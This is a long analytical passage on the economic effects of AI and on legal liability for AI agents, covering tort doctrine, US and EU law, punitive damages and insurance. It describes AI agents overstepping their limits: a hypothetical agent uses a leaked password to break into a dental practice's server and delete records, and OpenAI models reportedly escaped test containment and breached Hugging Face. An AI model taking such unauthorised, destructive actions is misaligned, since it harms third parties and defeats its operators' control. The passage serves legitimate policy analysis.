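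Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the income into a public fund. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship, and most of its people stayed poor while the ruling family grew rich. Kuwait's rulers share much of the money with citizens but keep most of the power. So a government that does not need its people's labour may still look after them, and the institutions it had beforehand seem to matter a lot. But all three countries still rely on human soldiers and officials, and in the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, governments eventually stop needing those either.

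*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That criticism seems fair, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes, and might well use them to stop data centres from being built. They would have a much better chance of forcing a change of course if the jobs went several years before governments could do without human police and officials than if both happened at once.

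### Whether owning capital would protect people

People who lose their wages could live on dividends, as Hanson's retirees do, but how many could do so depends on who owns the machines. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate unless governments stop it, because the return on capital usually exceeds the economy's growth rate. Many economists answered that capital has diminishing returns. A tenth lathe adds little output in a workshop with five machinists, so as owners accumulate capital, its return falls and workers' wages rise.

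In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this answer fails once robots can do the work. A robot can run the tenth lathe, so owners can keep investing without running short of workers. The podcast Askwho Casts AI, introducing its reading of the essay, sums up its question as whether Piketty might be right about the future even if he was wrong about the past. Trammell and Patel think that keeping inequality from becoming extreme would require a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries.

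The effect is large even if everyone earns the same return. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, nobody has a wage, and each household spends $15,000 a year. A household that starts with $150,000 breaks even indefinitely. One that starts with $200,000 has about $1 million after thirty years, while one that starts with $100,000 runs out of money in the twelfth year. Someone who starts with $1 billion and spends $10 million a year has almost $16 billion after thirty years, so the gap between that fortune and the $200,000 household's widens even though both grow.

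Falling prices would help the poorer household. If AI halved the cost of living, $75,000 would be enough to live on indefinitely. Hanson's hope that even a modest holding could pay for a comfortable life depends on this kind of growth, but it does nothing for people who own no capital. Land could also become more expensive as everything else got cheaper, since data centres need it too. And if the most profitable AI companies stayed private, a saver with an index fund might earn a lower return than other investors, because the fund would own little of what was growing fastest.

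Trammell and Patel's argument is about how unequal people would become if property rights held. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that they would hold, at least for small owners. A pensioner's shares are worth something because courts will enforce her claim and parliaments hesitate to tax it away. If she no longer mattered to these institutions as a worker, taxpayer or voter, owning shares would protect her only as far as the law had some other reason to respect her ownership. One possible reason, discussed earlier, is that AIs would worry about their own property if they saw hers taken, but this does not apply to obedient AIs that own nothing. The AIs' owners might worry about the precedent instead, though a tax on small savings would not necessarily worry people with large fortunes.

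Owning shares is also different from controlling a company. Shareholders can vote out a board, but most small investors leave the voting to a fund manager. If a company's plans became too complicated for people to follow, fund managers would probably ask an AI how to vote.

### How voters and the law could respond

Governments have often protected people whose labour was not in demand, notably pensioners, who can vote. A country could tax AI profits and pay everyone a share, or buy stakes in AI companies and distribute them while they were still cheap. Stakes would be safer than promised payments because governments find it harder to take back what people already own, although the Bolsheviks and Henry VIII did seize property on a large scale.

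The law can also require humans in jobs where lawmakers want someone to be accountable for decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention licensing rules for pilots and doctors, merger control, and privacy rules that stop one company from pooling everyone's data. Such rules would have an economic cost, and competition between countries would put pressure on them, since a country that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that didn't. A rule that kept a human in the job but let her approve whatever the AI proposed would be less expensive but also less effective.

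A fall in wages as a share of national income would be an early sign that *Gradual Disempowerment* is right about the economy. It would matter less if ordinary households' share of capital were rising quickly enough to make up for the lost wages. For the state, the signs would be a fall in the share of government revenue that comes from people's work and in the share of police and officials who are human. If small firms using AI took business from large ones, that would support Goldfarb's view over Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's.

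To judge whether voters and courts still had power over the companies that own the most AI, it would be useful to look at disputes between those companies and people with little money, such as over who gets electricity during a shortage. Elections and court hearings would be a poor guide because they would continue either way. If the public sometimes won, and the companies then complied at a real loss to themselves, voters and courts would still have power over them. If the public won only when the companies lost nothing, that power would probably be gone already.

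## Which legal rules make a developer answer for its AI

A court can order an AI company to pay for a harm only if a legal rule makes the company responsible for it. Current law gives AI systems no duties of their own, so any liability has to fall on the people who built, sold or used them. Some scholars think courts can nearly always identify those people under ordinary law, and that the law needs only modest changes to make them pay.

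### The people behind the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend the assumption behind this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to remain a tool that people can control. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and think its economic effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. They argue that the harm a system can do depends on both its capabilities and how much power people give it, and that companies can limit that power with monitoring, restricted permissions and emergency stops. They think developers and deployers should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with safety regulation where market pressure is too weak.

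Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that a machine-learning system cannot start learning until somebody has chosen what it should optimise. He treats that choice as the first in a chain of human decisions, which he divides into five layers.

Suppose a wholesaler asks an AI agent to find out why a dental practice has not paid an invoice. The agent finds a leaked password online, logs into the practice's server and deletes patient records while looking for the invoice. The practice loses $60,000 in repairs and cancelled appointments. Nobody at the wholesaler or the developer wanted this. In Hilbert's scheme, the decisions behind it might be these:

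| Layer | Who decides | Decision behind the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Developer | Rewarding the model for finishing tasks |
| 1. Training | Developer | How strongly to discourage the use of other people's passwords |
| 2. Deployment | Wholesaler, or the vendor that sold it the agent | Giving the agent open access to the internet |
| 3. Use | Wholesaler's employee | Telling it to find the invoice, with no limits on how |
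| 4. Oversight | Whoever runs the agent | Whether to check what it is doing and stop it |

A court would ask whether each party made the decision itself, whether that decision caused harm the party could have foreseen, and what share of the loss the party should pay.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the shape of the die but not how any one roll lands. If one task in 100,000 ends in a break-in and customers run a million tasks a day, the developer can expect ten break-ins a day, though it cannot predict which tasks will cause them. Its responsibility depends on what it knew, or should have known, about that risk.

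Hilbert writes that the chain of human choices would break only if a system replaced its goals with ones that did not derive from any human input, which he says no existing system can do. But a court cannot determine who was at fault just from an unbroken chain. Hilbert often compares developers to parents, but American law does not generally make parents pay for whatever their children do. In his scheme, a developer's responsibility depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable, which the victim would normally have to prove.

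### Negligence and who has the evidence

A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury, according to *Panel*, Keith's (2026) report on a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion of rogue agents. The dental practice can show what it lost but would find it much harder to show what the developer should have done differently.

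Weil points out that nobody has settled what reasonable care means in training, testing and containing a frontier model, and that the developer holds the relevant evidence. American courts can order a developer to hand over test results and training records, but the victim first has to sue the right developer and persuade a judge that the claim is plausible. The victim may not know which developer that is. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the breach of its systems but could not identify the model behind them until OpenAI came forward.

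The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of carelessness in 1947. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is careless when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the developer's agents cause 100 break-ins like this one each year, costing the victims $6 million in total. A filter that stops agents from using passwords they find online would prevent half of that harm, or $3 million a year. If the filter costs $1 million a year, the developer is careless to leave it out. If the filter also blocks legitimate logins, bringing its total cost to $4 million a year, leaving it out is reasonable and the practice gets nothing. Only the developer is likely to know these figures.

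A developer's liability also depends on the kind of loss. American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. A patient who had an allergic reaction because her records were missing would have a stronger claim than the practice would for its cancelled appointments.

To deal with the shortage of evidence, Hilbert would presume a system defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

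### Software in place of an employee

If a clerk at the wholesaler had used the leaked password to look for the invoice, the practice could probably have sued the wholesaler under vicarious liability, even if the wholesaler had trained her carefully. But vicarious liability makes an employer liable only for wrongs its employees commit, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. The wholesaler would therefore have reduced its liability by replacing the clerk with software.

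Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that excusing companies in this way would encourage them to replace people with AI just to escape blame. He thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Courts have already held companies responsible for what their software says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a discount its chatbot had promised, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries.

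Dickinson Wright bases the deployer's liability on a different rule. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This works well for promises, because a company generally has to honour an offer made in its name, but less well for accidents. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is not usually liable for the crash, even though the car is his instrument. The practice would therefore still have to show that somebody at the wholesaler was careless.

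It is also unclear how these rules would apply to the developer. Hilbert accepts that vicarious liability for an AI agent naturally falls on its deployer, and that it is uncertain whether it extends to the company that trained the model. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let a job applicant argue that a vendor of AI hiring tools had acted as an employer's agent. Hilbert presents the case as a finding of liability, but Dickinson Wright reports only that the court let the claim proceed. Even if the applicant wins, the agent in that argument is the vendor, a company with its own legal duties, rather than the AI.

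Giving AI systems legal duties would not completely solve the problem. Weil thinks a developer could then be vicariously liable for wrongs its system committed while doing an assigned task, for example by doing it too ruthlessly. But if the system was pursuing an unintended goal it had acquired in training, the developer would probably escape liability, like the nightclub whose bouncer left his post.

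### Products and defects

Product liability can apply directly to the developer, because it covers manufacturers and in most American states protects bystanders as well as buyers. But courts have traditionally treated products as physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old's suicide after he became attached to a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in 2025. Hilbert writes that most courts have looked instead at individual design features.

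Focusing on a product's features also helps plaintiffs get past Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge held that the law protected publishing decisions but not design choices such as beauty filters. Companies have also argued that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots say. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. An agent that deletes files is an easier case because the harm isn't caused by words.

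Even if the agent is a product, the practice has to show that it was defective. A manufacturer is strictly liable when a bottle explodes because of a flaw in that particular bottle. But every customer of an AI model typically gets the same model, so a flaw in it is nearly always a design flaw. For design flaws, American courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The practice would have to propose something like the password filter and show that it would have worked at an acceptable cost. This test is close to Hand's calculation, so the practice would need much the same evidence.

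Liability under product law traditionally depends on whether the defect existed when the product left the manufacturer. But an AI developer may update its model every few weeks, and a customer may remove some of the model's safeguards. Hilbert would reduce the developer's share of liability when someone downstream removes safeguards, and would make each party responsible for monitoring what it still controls.

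Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI is a product by classifying it as one, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes its standard as a "failure to exercise reasonable care". A victim suing on that ground would therefore still have to prove something like negligence, despite the product label.

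### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil would avoid the argument about fault by making frontier AI development subject to strict liability, as blasting is. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law, sets two conditions for such liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

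Weil's main evidence is the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them, and tested the models in an isolated environment with tight limits on network access. Weil does not think these precautions were obviously careless, but the models still broke out, so a substantial risk remained.

Under strict liability, courts would not need to decide whether the password filter was worth installing. If the filter cost $4 million and prevented $3 million of harm, the developer would still leave it out, but it would pay for the $6 million of harm its agents caused. It would also have a reason to look for a cheaper precaution that no plaintiff had thought of.

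The dental practice might still lose, because its loss was financial and because hundreds of millions of people use AI, which makes it hard to call the activity uncommon. One reply is that only a few companies develop frontier models, just as few people handle explosives although many use roads built with them.

A harder question is who counts as the keeper in the wild-animal analogy. The law holds a zoo liable for its tiger, but usually not the breeder who sold it. Hilbert uses the same comparison and holds responsible whoever chose to engage the dangerous agent, which in the dental case would be the wholesaler. Blasting raises the same problem, because the blaster is strictly liable and the dynamite factory generally is not. OpenAI built and ran the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the analogies fit that case better than they fit a model sold to thousands of businesses.

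Bills in Rhode Island and New York avoid this difficulty by naming the developer. As Weil summarises them, somebody should be liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. If no user, and nobody who adapted the model, intended the conduct or was negligent about it, the developer pays, however careful it was. Breaking into a server with a leaked password would be a civil wrong if a human did it, so the practice could claim from the developer if the wholesaler had behaved reasonably.

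This rule fills the gap in vicarious liability without making the AI a legal person. It is narrower than the rule for blasting because it covers only conduct that would be wrongful in a human. It also gives the developer a reason to argue that its customer was careless. If the developer proved that and the customer was bankrupt, the victim might collect nothing unless they could also prove that the developer was negligent.

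### Computer crime without an intruder

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright notes that it also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000, and the dental practice has easily lost that much. The agent did what the statute describes, but the statute applies to people and companies with a state of mind. The wholesaler intended only to find an invoice, and the developer had never heard of the practice.

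In October 2026 Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the existing statute to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them.

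A developer that published test results showing its model's hacking abilities could hardly deny knowing about them. Skipping the tests would not necessarily protect it, because "reason to know" covers a company that ignored obvious signs. Even if the developer knew or had reason to know, the parties would still have to argue about what safeguards were reasonable.

The bill would therefore criminally punish developers for something close to negligence. Murphy says company heads could face prison. Speakers at the panel Keith reports on warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its AI agent did something unlawful. They also noted that some criminal statutes already require only recklessness, meaning knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

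Hawley has described the standard in different ways. In a newspaper article quoted by MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that companies should be liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion". Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that he asked for the same product liability standards that other manufacturers face. The difference could decide the dental practice's case, because a developer that weighed the break-in risk honestly but misjudged it could be liable for unreasonable safeguards without having been reckless.

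### What California's statute changes

California does not let a developer defend itself by arguing that the agent decided on the break-in by itself and that no human caused the loss. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from claiming that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

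The section does not create a new right to sue. The dental practice would still rely on an older duty to take ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites in its analysis of the bill. The defendant keeps its other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. It could no longer argue that the AI did it, but its lawyers could use the same evidence of the agent's unexpected behaviour to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did.

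Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban's clearest effect may be on how a jury divides the damages. Suppose jurors wanted to assign 40% of the $60,000 loss to the developer, 20% to the wholesaler and 40% to the AI. The practice could never collect that last $24,000 from the AI. Under section 1714.46, the jury would presumably have to divide the whole loss among people and companies, possibly including the practice itself if it had been careless with the password.

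### The European directive

The European Union has gone further in treating software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers commercial software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account a system's ability to keep learning after release, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

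The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a claimant can have it presumed by showing that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

But the directive compensates only natural persons (human beings). It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, and an invasion of privacy or an act of discrimination is not by itself grounds for a claim. The patient could claim for her allergic reaction if she could connect it to a defect in the agent. The dental practice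 could not claim for its deleted records or cancelled appointments, and a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim either.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could matter a lot for AI, because if no developer can reliably verify how a model will behave, a company may argue that nobody could have found the flaw. The victim would reply that everyone knew models sometimes behave this way, even if nobody could predict the particular case.

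The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. Both companies and consumers could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI therefore still depend mainly on national law, which varies. German law usually requires fault, while French law makes the keeper of a thing liable even without fault, though it is uncertain how far that rule extends to software.

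### Whether American states can keep their own rules

Most American liability law is state law, which Congress can override, or "pre-empt". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so section 1714.46 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

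Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz responded with a bill to reverse Trump's order for a moratorium on state AI laws (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz introduce legislation to reverse Trump’s state AI law moratorium*). When Dickinson Wright reviewed the law in November 2026, there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents.

The effect of pre-emption would depend on its wording. If Congress overrode only statutes written specifically for AI, the dental practice would lose the benefit of section 1714.46 but could still sue for negligence. If Congress also overrode ordinary tort claims against developers without creating a federal claim in their place, the practice might be able to sue only the wholesaler.

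### Contracts that shift the cost to customers

Developers can also try to reduce their liability by contract. Dickinson Wright describes commercial terms that make the business customer responsible for the AI's mistakes. Those terms would bind the wholesaler, but the dental practice never agreed to them, so it could still sue the developer.

The contract could still decide who finally paid. Suppose a court made the developer pay $42,000 of the practice's loss and the wholesaler $18,000. A clause making the customer responsible might stop the wholesaler from recovering its $18,000 from the developer. If the contract also included an indemnity, requiring the wholesaler to reimburse the developer for claims by outsiders, the wholesaler could end up paying the full $60,000. The developer would then bear the cost only if the wholesaler could not pay or a court refused to enforce the indemnity.

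Such a clause can be sensible between companies that understand the risk. A bank might accept it in return for a lower price and then restrict what the agent can do. But a small wholesaler cannot inspect the model's training, so it has little idea what risk it is accepting, and it cannot easily negotiate the terms. The clause would also give the developer less reason to fix the problem, even though the developer could fix it for all its customers at once.

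Legislators can forbid such clauses. The European directive does not let manufacturers exclude their liability to injured people by contract. In the United States, FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes a proposal that would require providers of certain agents to act prudently, keep records their users can check, and accept duties that no contract could waive. Those duties appear to protect mainly the agents' own users. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is aimed at people in the dental practice's position. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

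### Whether the developer is the right party to pay

Strict liability could discourage useful products, because a developer would pay for the harm its AI caused but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical research agent would be worth $50 million to society, of which the developer would keep $10 million, and would cause $12 million of harm even with reasonable safeguards. A strictly liable developer would not release it, and society would lose $38 million in net benefit. Under negligence, a developer that took those safeguards would not be liable, so it would release the agent and the victims would bear the harm. But if the agent were worth only $10 million in total, it would do more harm than good, and strict liability would keep it off the market while negligence would allow it.

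Governments could subsidise the most valuable uses of AI, or compensate victims from public funds, instead of weakening liability for every developer. But they would have to decide which uses deserved support, and might judge this no better than courts judge reasonable care.

Courts are also slow and inconsistent. Hilbert notes that injury lawsuits take years and that federal appeals courts disagree about how Section 230 applies to algorithms. By the time a jury heard the dental practice's case, the developer might have replaced the model several times. Hilbert therefore wants not only lawsuits but also a specialised regulator that could require companies to get approval before releasing the most dangerous systems.

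Critics also object that the developer may be the wrong party to prevent the harm. *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* summarises their argument that restricting models can block productive uses while doing little to prevent harm, and describes many of these criticisms as compelling. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a fraudster or an honest advertiser. An email provider has a better chance of stopping the fraud because it can see the same message going to thousands of strangers.

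Which party can prevent harm most cheaply depends partly on how many customers share the problem. If the wholesaler could have blocked the agent's internet access for $500, and retraining the model would have cost the developer $5 million, it makes sense to hold the wholesaler responsible. But if 20,000 customers would each have to spend $500, the total would be $10 million, and retraining would be cheaper. A court hearing one case at a time will see the wholesaler's $500 more easily than the total across all customers.

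Hilbert's method could divide the cost between the developer and the wholesaler, though a jury would have to estimate the shares. The Rhode Island and New York bills would make the developer pay only if the user and anyone who had adapted the model were blameless. No customer is involved when harm occurs during a developer's own tests, as in the Hugging Face breach, so these arguments for holding customers responsible don't apply. Weil points out that most existing and proposed AI regulation applies only once a company releases a system to outsiders, so before then liability may be the main legal pressure on the developer to be careful.

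## Whether damages and insurance can deter a catastrophe

A developer that loses a lawsuit can pay only what it owns. A large AI company could easily pay the dental practice's $60,000, but some of the harms people fear from advanced AI would cost more than any company is worth. Damages would cover at most part of such a loss, and the developer would know this when deciding how much to spend on safety.

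### A harm bigger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when someone cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. They have no financial reason to worry about the part they cannot pay for, so they take too little care and do more of the risky activity than they would if they had to pay for all the harm.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, so a $2 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing that costs it only $0.5 billion on average. Skipping the precaution therefore saves it an average of $1.5 billion. Doubling the damages would not change this, because a catastrophe would already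 cost the developer everything it has.

Ordinary damages are too weak only if the chance of disaster is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 250. Below that range, the precaution would cost more than the expected harm it prevented, so society would not want it. Above it, the developer would buy the precaution just to protect its own $500 billion. People who disagree about the size of the risk may therefore also disagree about whether there is a judgment-proof problem to solve.

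Victims might collect much less than $500 billion. A company's market value mostly reflects expected profits, and a disaster could wipe out most of that value before a court reached a verdict. The prospect of that loss would still deter the owners, but the money would not go to the victims. Even $20 billion is a lot of cash to raise. BP promised that much to a compensation fund after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and its total bill eventually passed $60 billion, which it paid over many years from oil revenue and asset sales. A developer that spent more than it earned would have to ask investors for the money just after the disaster had made them less willing to invest.

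Shavell also found that strict liability, which Weil favours for frontier AI, can be weaker than negligence against a company that cannot pay in full. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $0.4 billion and cuts the chance of disaster from 10 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the developer's expected payment from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion. That saves only $0.3 billion, so the developer does not take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing, so the precaution saves it the whole $0.5 billion. But negligence has this advantage only if a court can tell that reasonable care included the precaution.

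Even a developer that could pay damages might take too little care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other pressures on frontier developers: they are racing for market share, they pay for safety research that also benefits their rivals, and many of their founders are overconfident. A developer that expected the government to rescue it would have even less to fear from a lawsuit.

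### Making smaller accidents pay for the large one

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay damages for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Some AI accidents will be small enough for the developer to pay for. If the conduct behind such an accident also risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for or insure, the court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victim lost. The size of the award would depend on the uninsurable risk the developer had taken.

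In the example, society expects to lose $10 billion and the developer expects to pay $0.5 billion, which leaves a gap of $9.5 billion. If the model has a 5% chance of causing a survivable accident, an award of $190 billion after each one would close the gap, because 5% of $190 billion is $9.5 billion. If the chance is only 0.2%, the award would have to be $4.75 trillion, which the developer could not pay.

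A smaller award might persuade the developer to buy the $2 billion precaution, since the developer needs only $1.5 billion more in financial incentive to do so. The table excludes ordinary compensation, and its figures hold only if the precaution would also prevent the smaller accidents.

| Chance of a survivable accident | Award that covers the missing $9.5 billion | Award that makes the precaution worth buying |
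|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | $190 billion | $30 billion |
| 2 in 100 | $475 billion | $75 billion |
| 2 in 1,000 | $4.75 trillion | $750 billion |

The developer could pay every award in the table except the two in the last row, so Weil's remedy works only if survivable accidents are fairly common compared with the disaster. The smaller awards are also hard to use, because a court would have to know which precautions the developer had turned down and what those would have cost.

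A very large award also weakens the deterrent effect of later ones, because the developer has less left to lose. After paying $190 billion, the developer would have $310 billion left, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all of it would be an expected loss of $0.31 billion instead of $0.5 billion. After a second such award, it would have $120 billion left, and the expected loss would fall to $0.12 billion.

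The remedy also depends on the same precaution preventing both kinds of harm. Suppose a $300 million filter stopped the smaller accidents but left the risk of disaster unchanged. The developer would install the filter, avoid the punitive damages, and still have no reason to buy the $2 billion precaution. Weil recognises this problem and would adjust awards for how closely the two risks are correlated. They are probably correlated in a case like the Hugging Face breach, because better containment during testing should make both small and large escapes less likely. But a filter that stops a chatbot from making up insults about real people would do little against a system trying to seize a power grid. Whether precautions against the largest risks exist is a separate question.

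Someone would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened. One expert might tell the jury that it was 1 in 1,000, and another that it was 1 in 100,000. If the second estimate is right, the expected loss is $100 million and the missing part is $95 million, so an award of $190 billion would be a hundred times too large. A developer that feared such mistakes might abandon a model that was worth releasing.

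### What American courts would allow

American courts normally award punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil wants them available without either, since a developer can impose a huge risk while behaving no worse than its competitors. Judges could move the law in that direction slowly, and state legislatures could do it faster, though several states cap punitive awards by statute.

The constitutional limit on punitive damages is harder to get around. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If an AI agent did $100 million of damage, a nine-to-one limit would allow punitive damages of $900 million. At a 5% chance of such an accident, that would add only $45 million of the missing $9.5 billion to the developer's expected liability. A nine-to-one award would reach the necessary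 $190 billion only if the survivable accident did about $21 billion of harm.

*TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is more helpful to Weil. The Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on compensation of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) forbids juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and an AI catastrophe would threaten almost everyone. A lawyer could argue that an award for risk is different from an award for other people's injuries, but nobody can be confident that the Court would agree, especially with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

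California and New York also bar companies from insuring themselves against punitive damages. The usual reason is that a punishment should hurt the offender. Weil's awards have a different purpose, and insurance would help achieve it, because insurers would have to price the awards into premiums that the developer pays before any accident.

### What an insurer adds

Lawmakers could require a developer to insure against harm it could not pay for itself. Weil favours such a requirement, with more cover for more dangerous systems. Developers would not buy enough cover voluntarily, as Shavell explained, because most of the premium would protect other people. Full insurance against the $10 trillion disaster would cost at least $10 billion but save the developer an expected loss of only $0.5 billion.

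No insurer could cover the full range of possible losses from a catastrophe, because reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, hold less than $1 trillion of capital worldwide. A law might therefore require coverage for only part of that range, such as the first $20 billion.

Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, so its insurer expects to pay out $1 billion a year. A precaution costing $200 million would halve the risk. If the insurer can check that the developer has taken the precaution, it can cut the premium by $500 million, which gives the developer a good reason to take it. If the insurer cannot check, it charges the same either way, and the developer saves $200 million by skipping the precaution. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears the loss.

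The insurer could instead make the developer pay the first part of any loss. But with a $2 billion deductible, the precaution would save the developer only $50 million a year on average. The deductible would have to exceed $8 billion before the precaution saved the developer more than it cost, and a policy with a deductible that high would leave much of the risk uninsured. So whether insurance deters the developer depends largely on whether the insurer can see what happens inside the company.

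As Trout describes, insurers monitor policyholders, make cover conditional on safety standards, refuse claims from policyholders who broke the terms, and sometimes pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But they have also underpriced risks to win customers and accepted superficial compliance in place of safety. Some have encouraged policyholders to hide information. After a data breach, for example, lawyers working under a cyber insurance policy have often discouraged investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the report.

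Trout thinks insurers could do the most good where a product might cause catastrophic harm to people who aren't its customers. Customers already punish a company whose product keeps failing them by buying elsewhere, but bystanders can't do that. Trout would therefore have the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes with a single specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then be inspecting itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose business is AI insurance, though the company did not pay for the research.

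A compulsory premium would also help with overconfidence. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the developers who get ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. If a founder believes the chance of a $20 billion accident is 1 in 10,000, he will expect to lose $2 million, and the threat of a lawsuit won't worry him much. If his insurer believes the chance is 1 in 100, it will charge him at least $200 million, which he must pay whether or not he agrees with the estimate.

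### The nuclear precedent

Trout's model for this is the American nuclear industry. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on their liability for accidents. Each operator of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together these sources provide about $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that amount and leaves any further compensation to Congress.

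After a serious enough release of radiation, operators also give up most of their legal defences, which makes them strictly liable in practice. The operator's insurance covers its suppliers too, so victims do not have to work out whether a valve maker or an engineering firm was at fault.

Because nuclear operators pool the cost of accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. The insurers provide liability cover through a single pool and send specialised engineers to inspect reactors. A separate mutual insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. According to Trout, when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Few AI regulators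 have comparable influence over a company's management.

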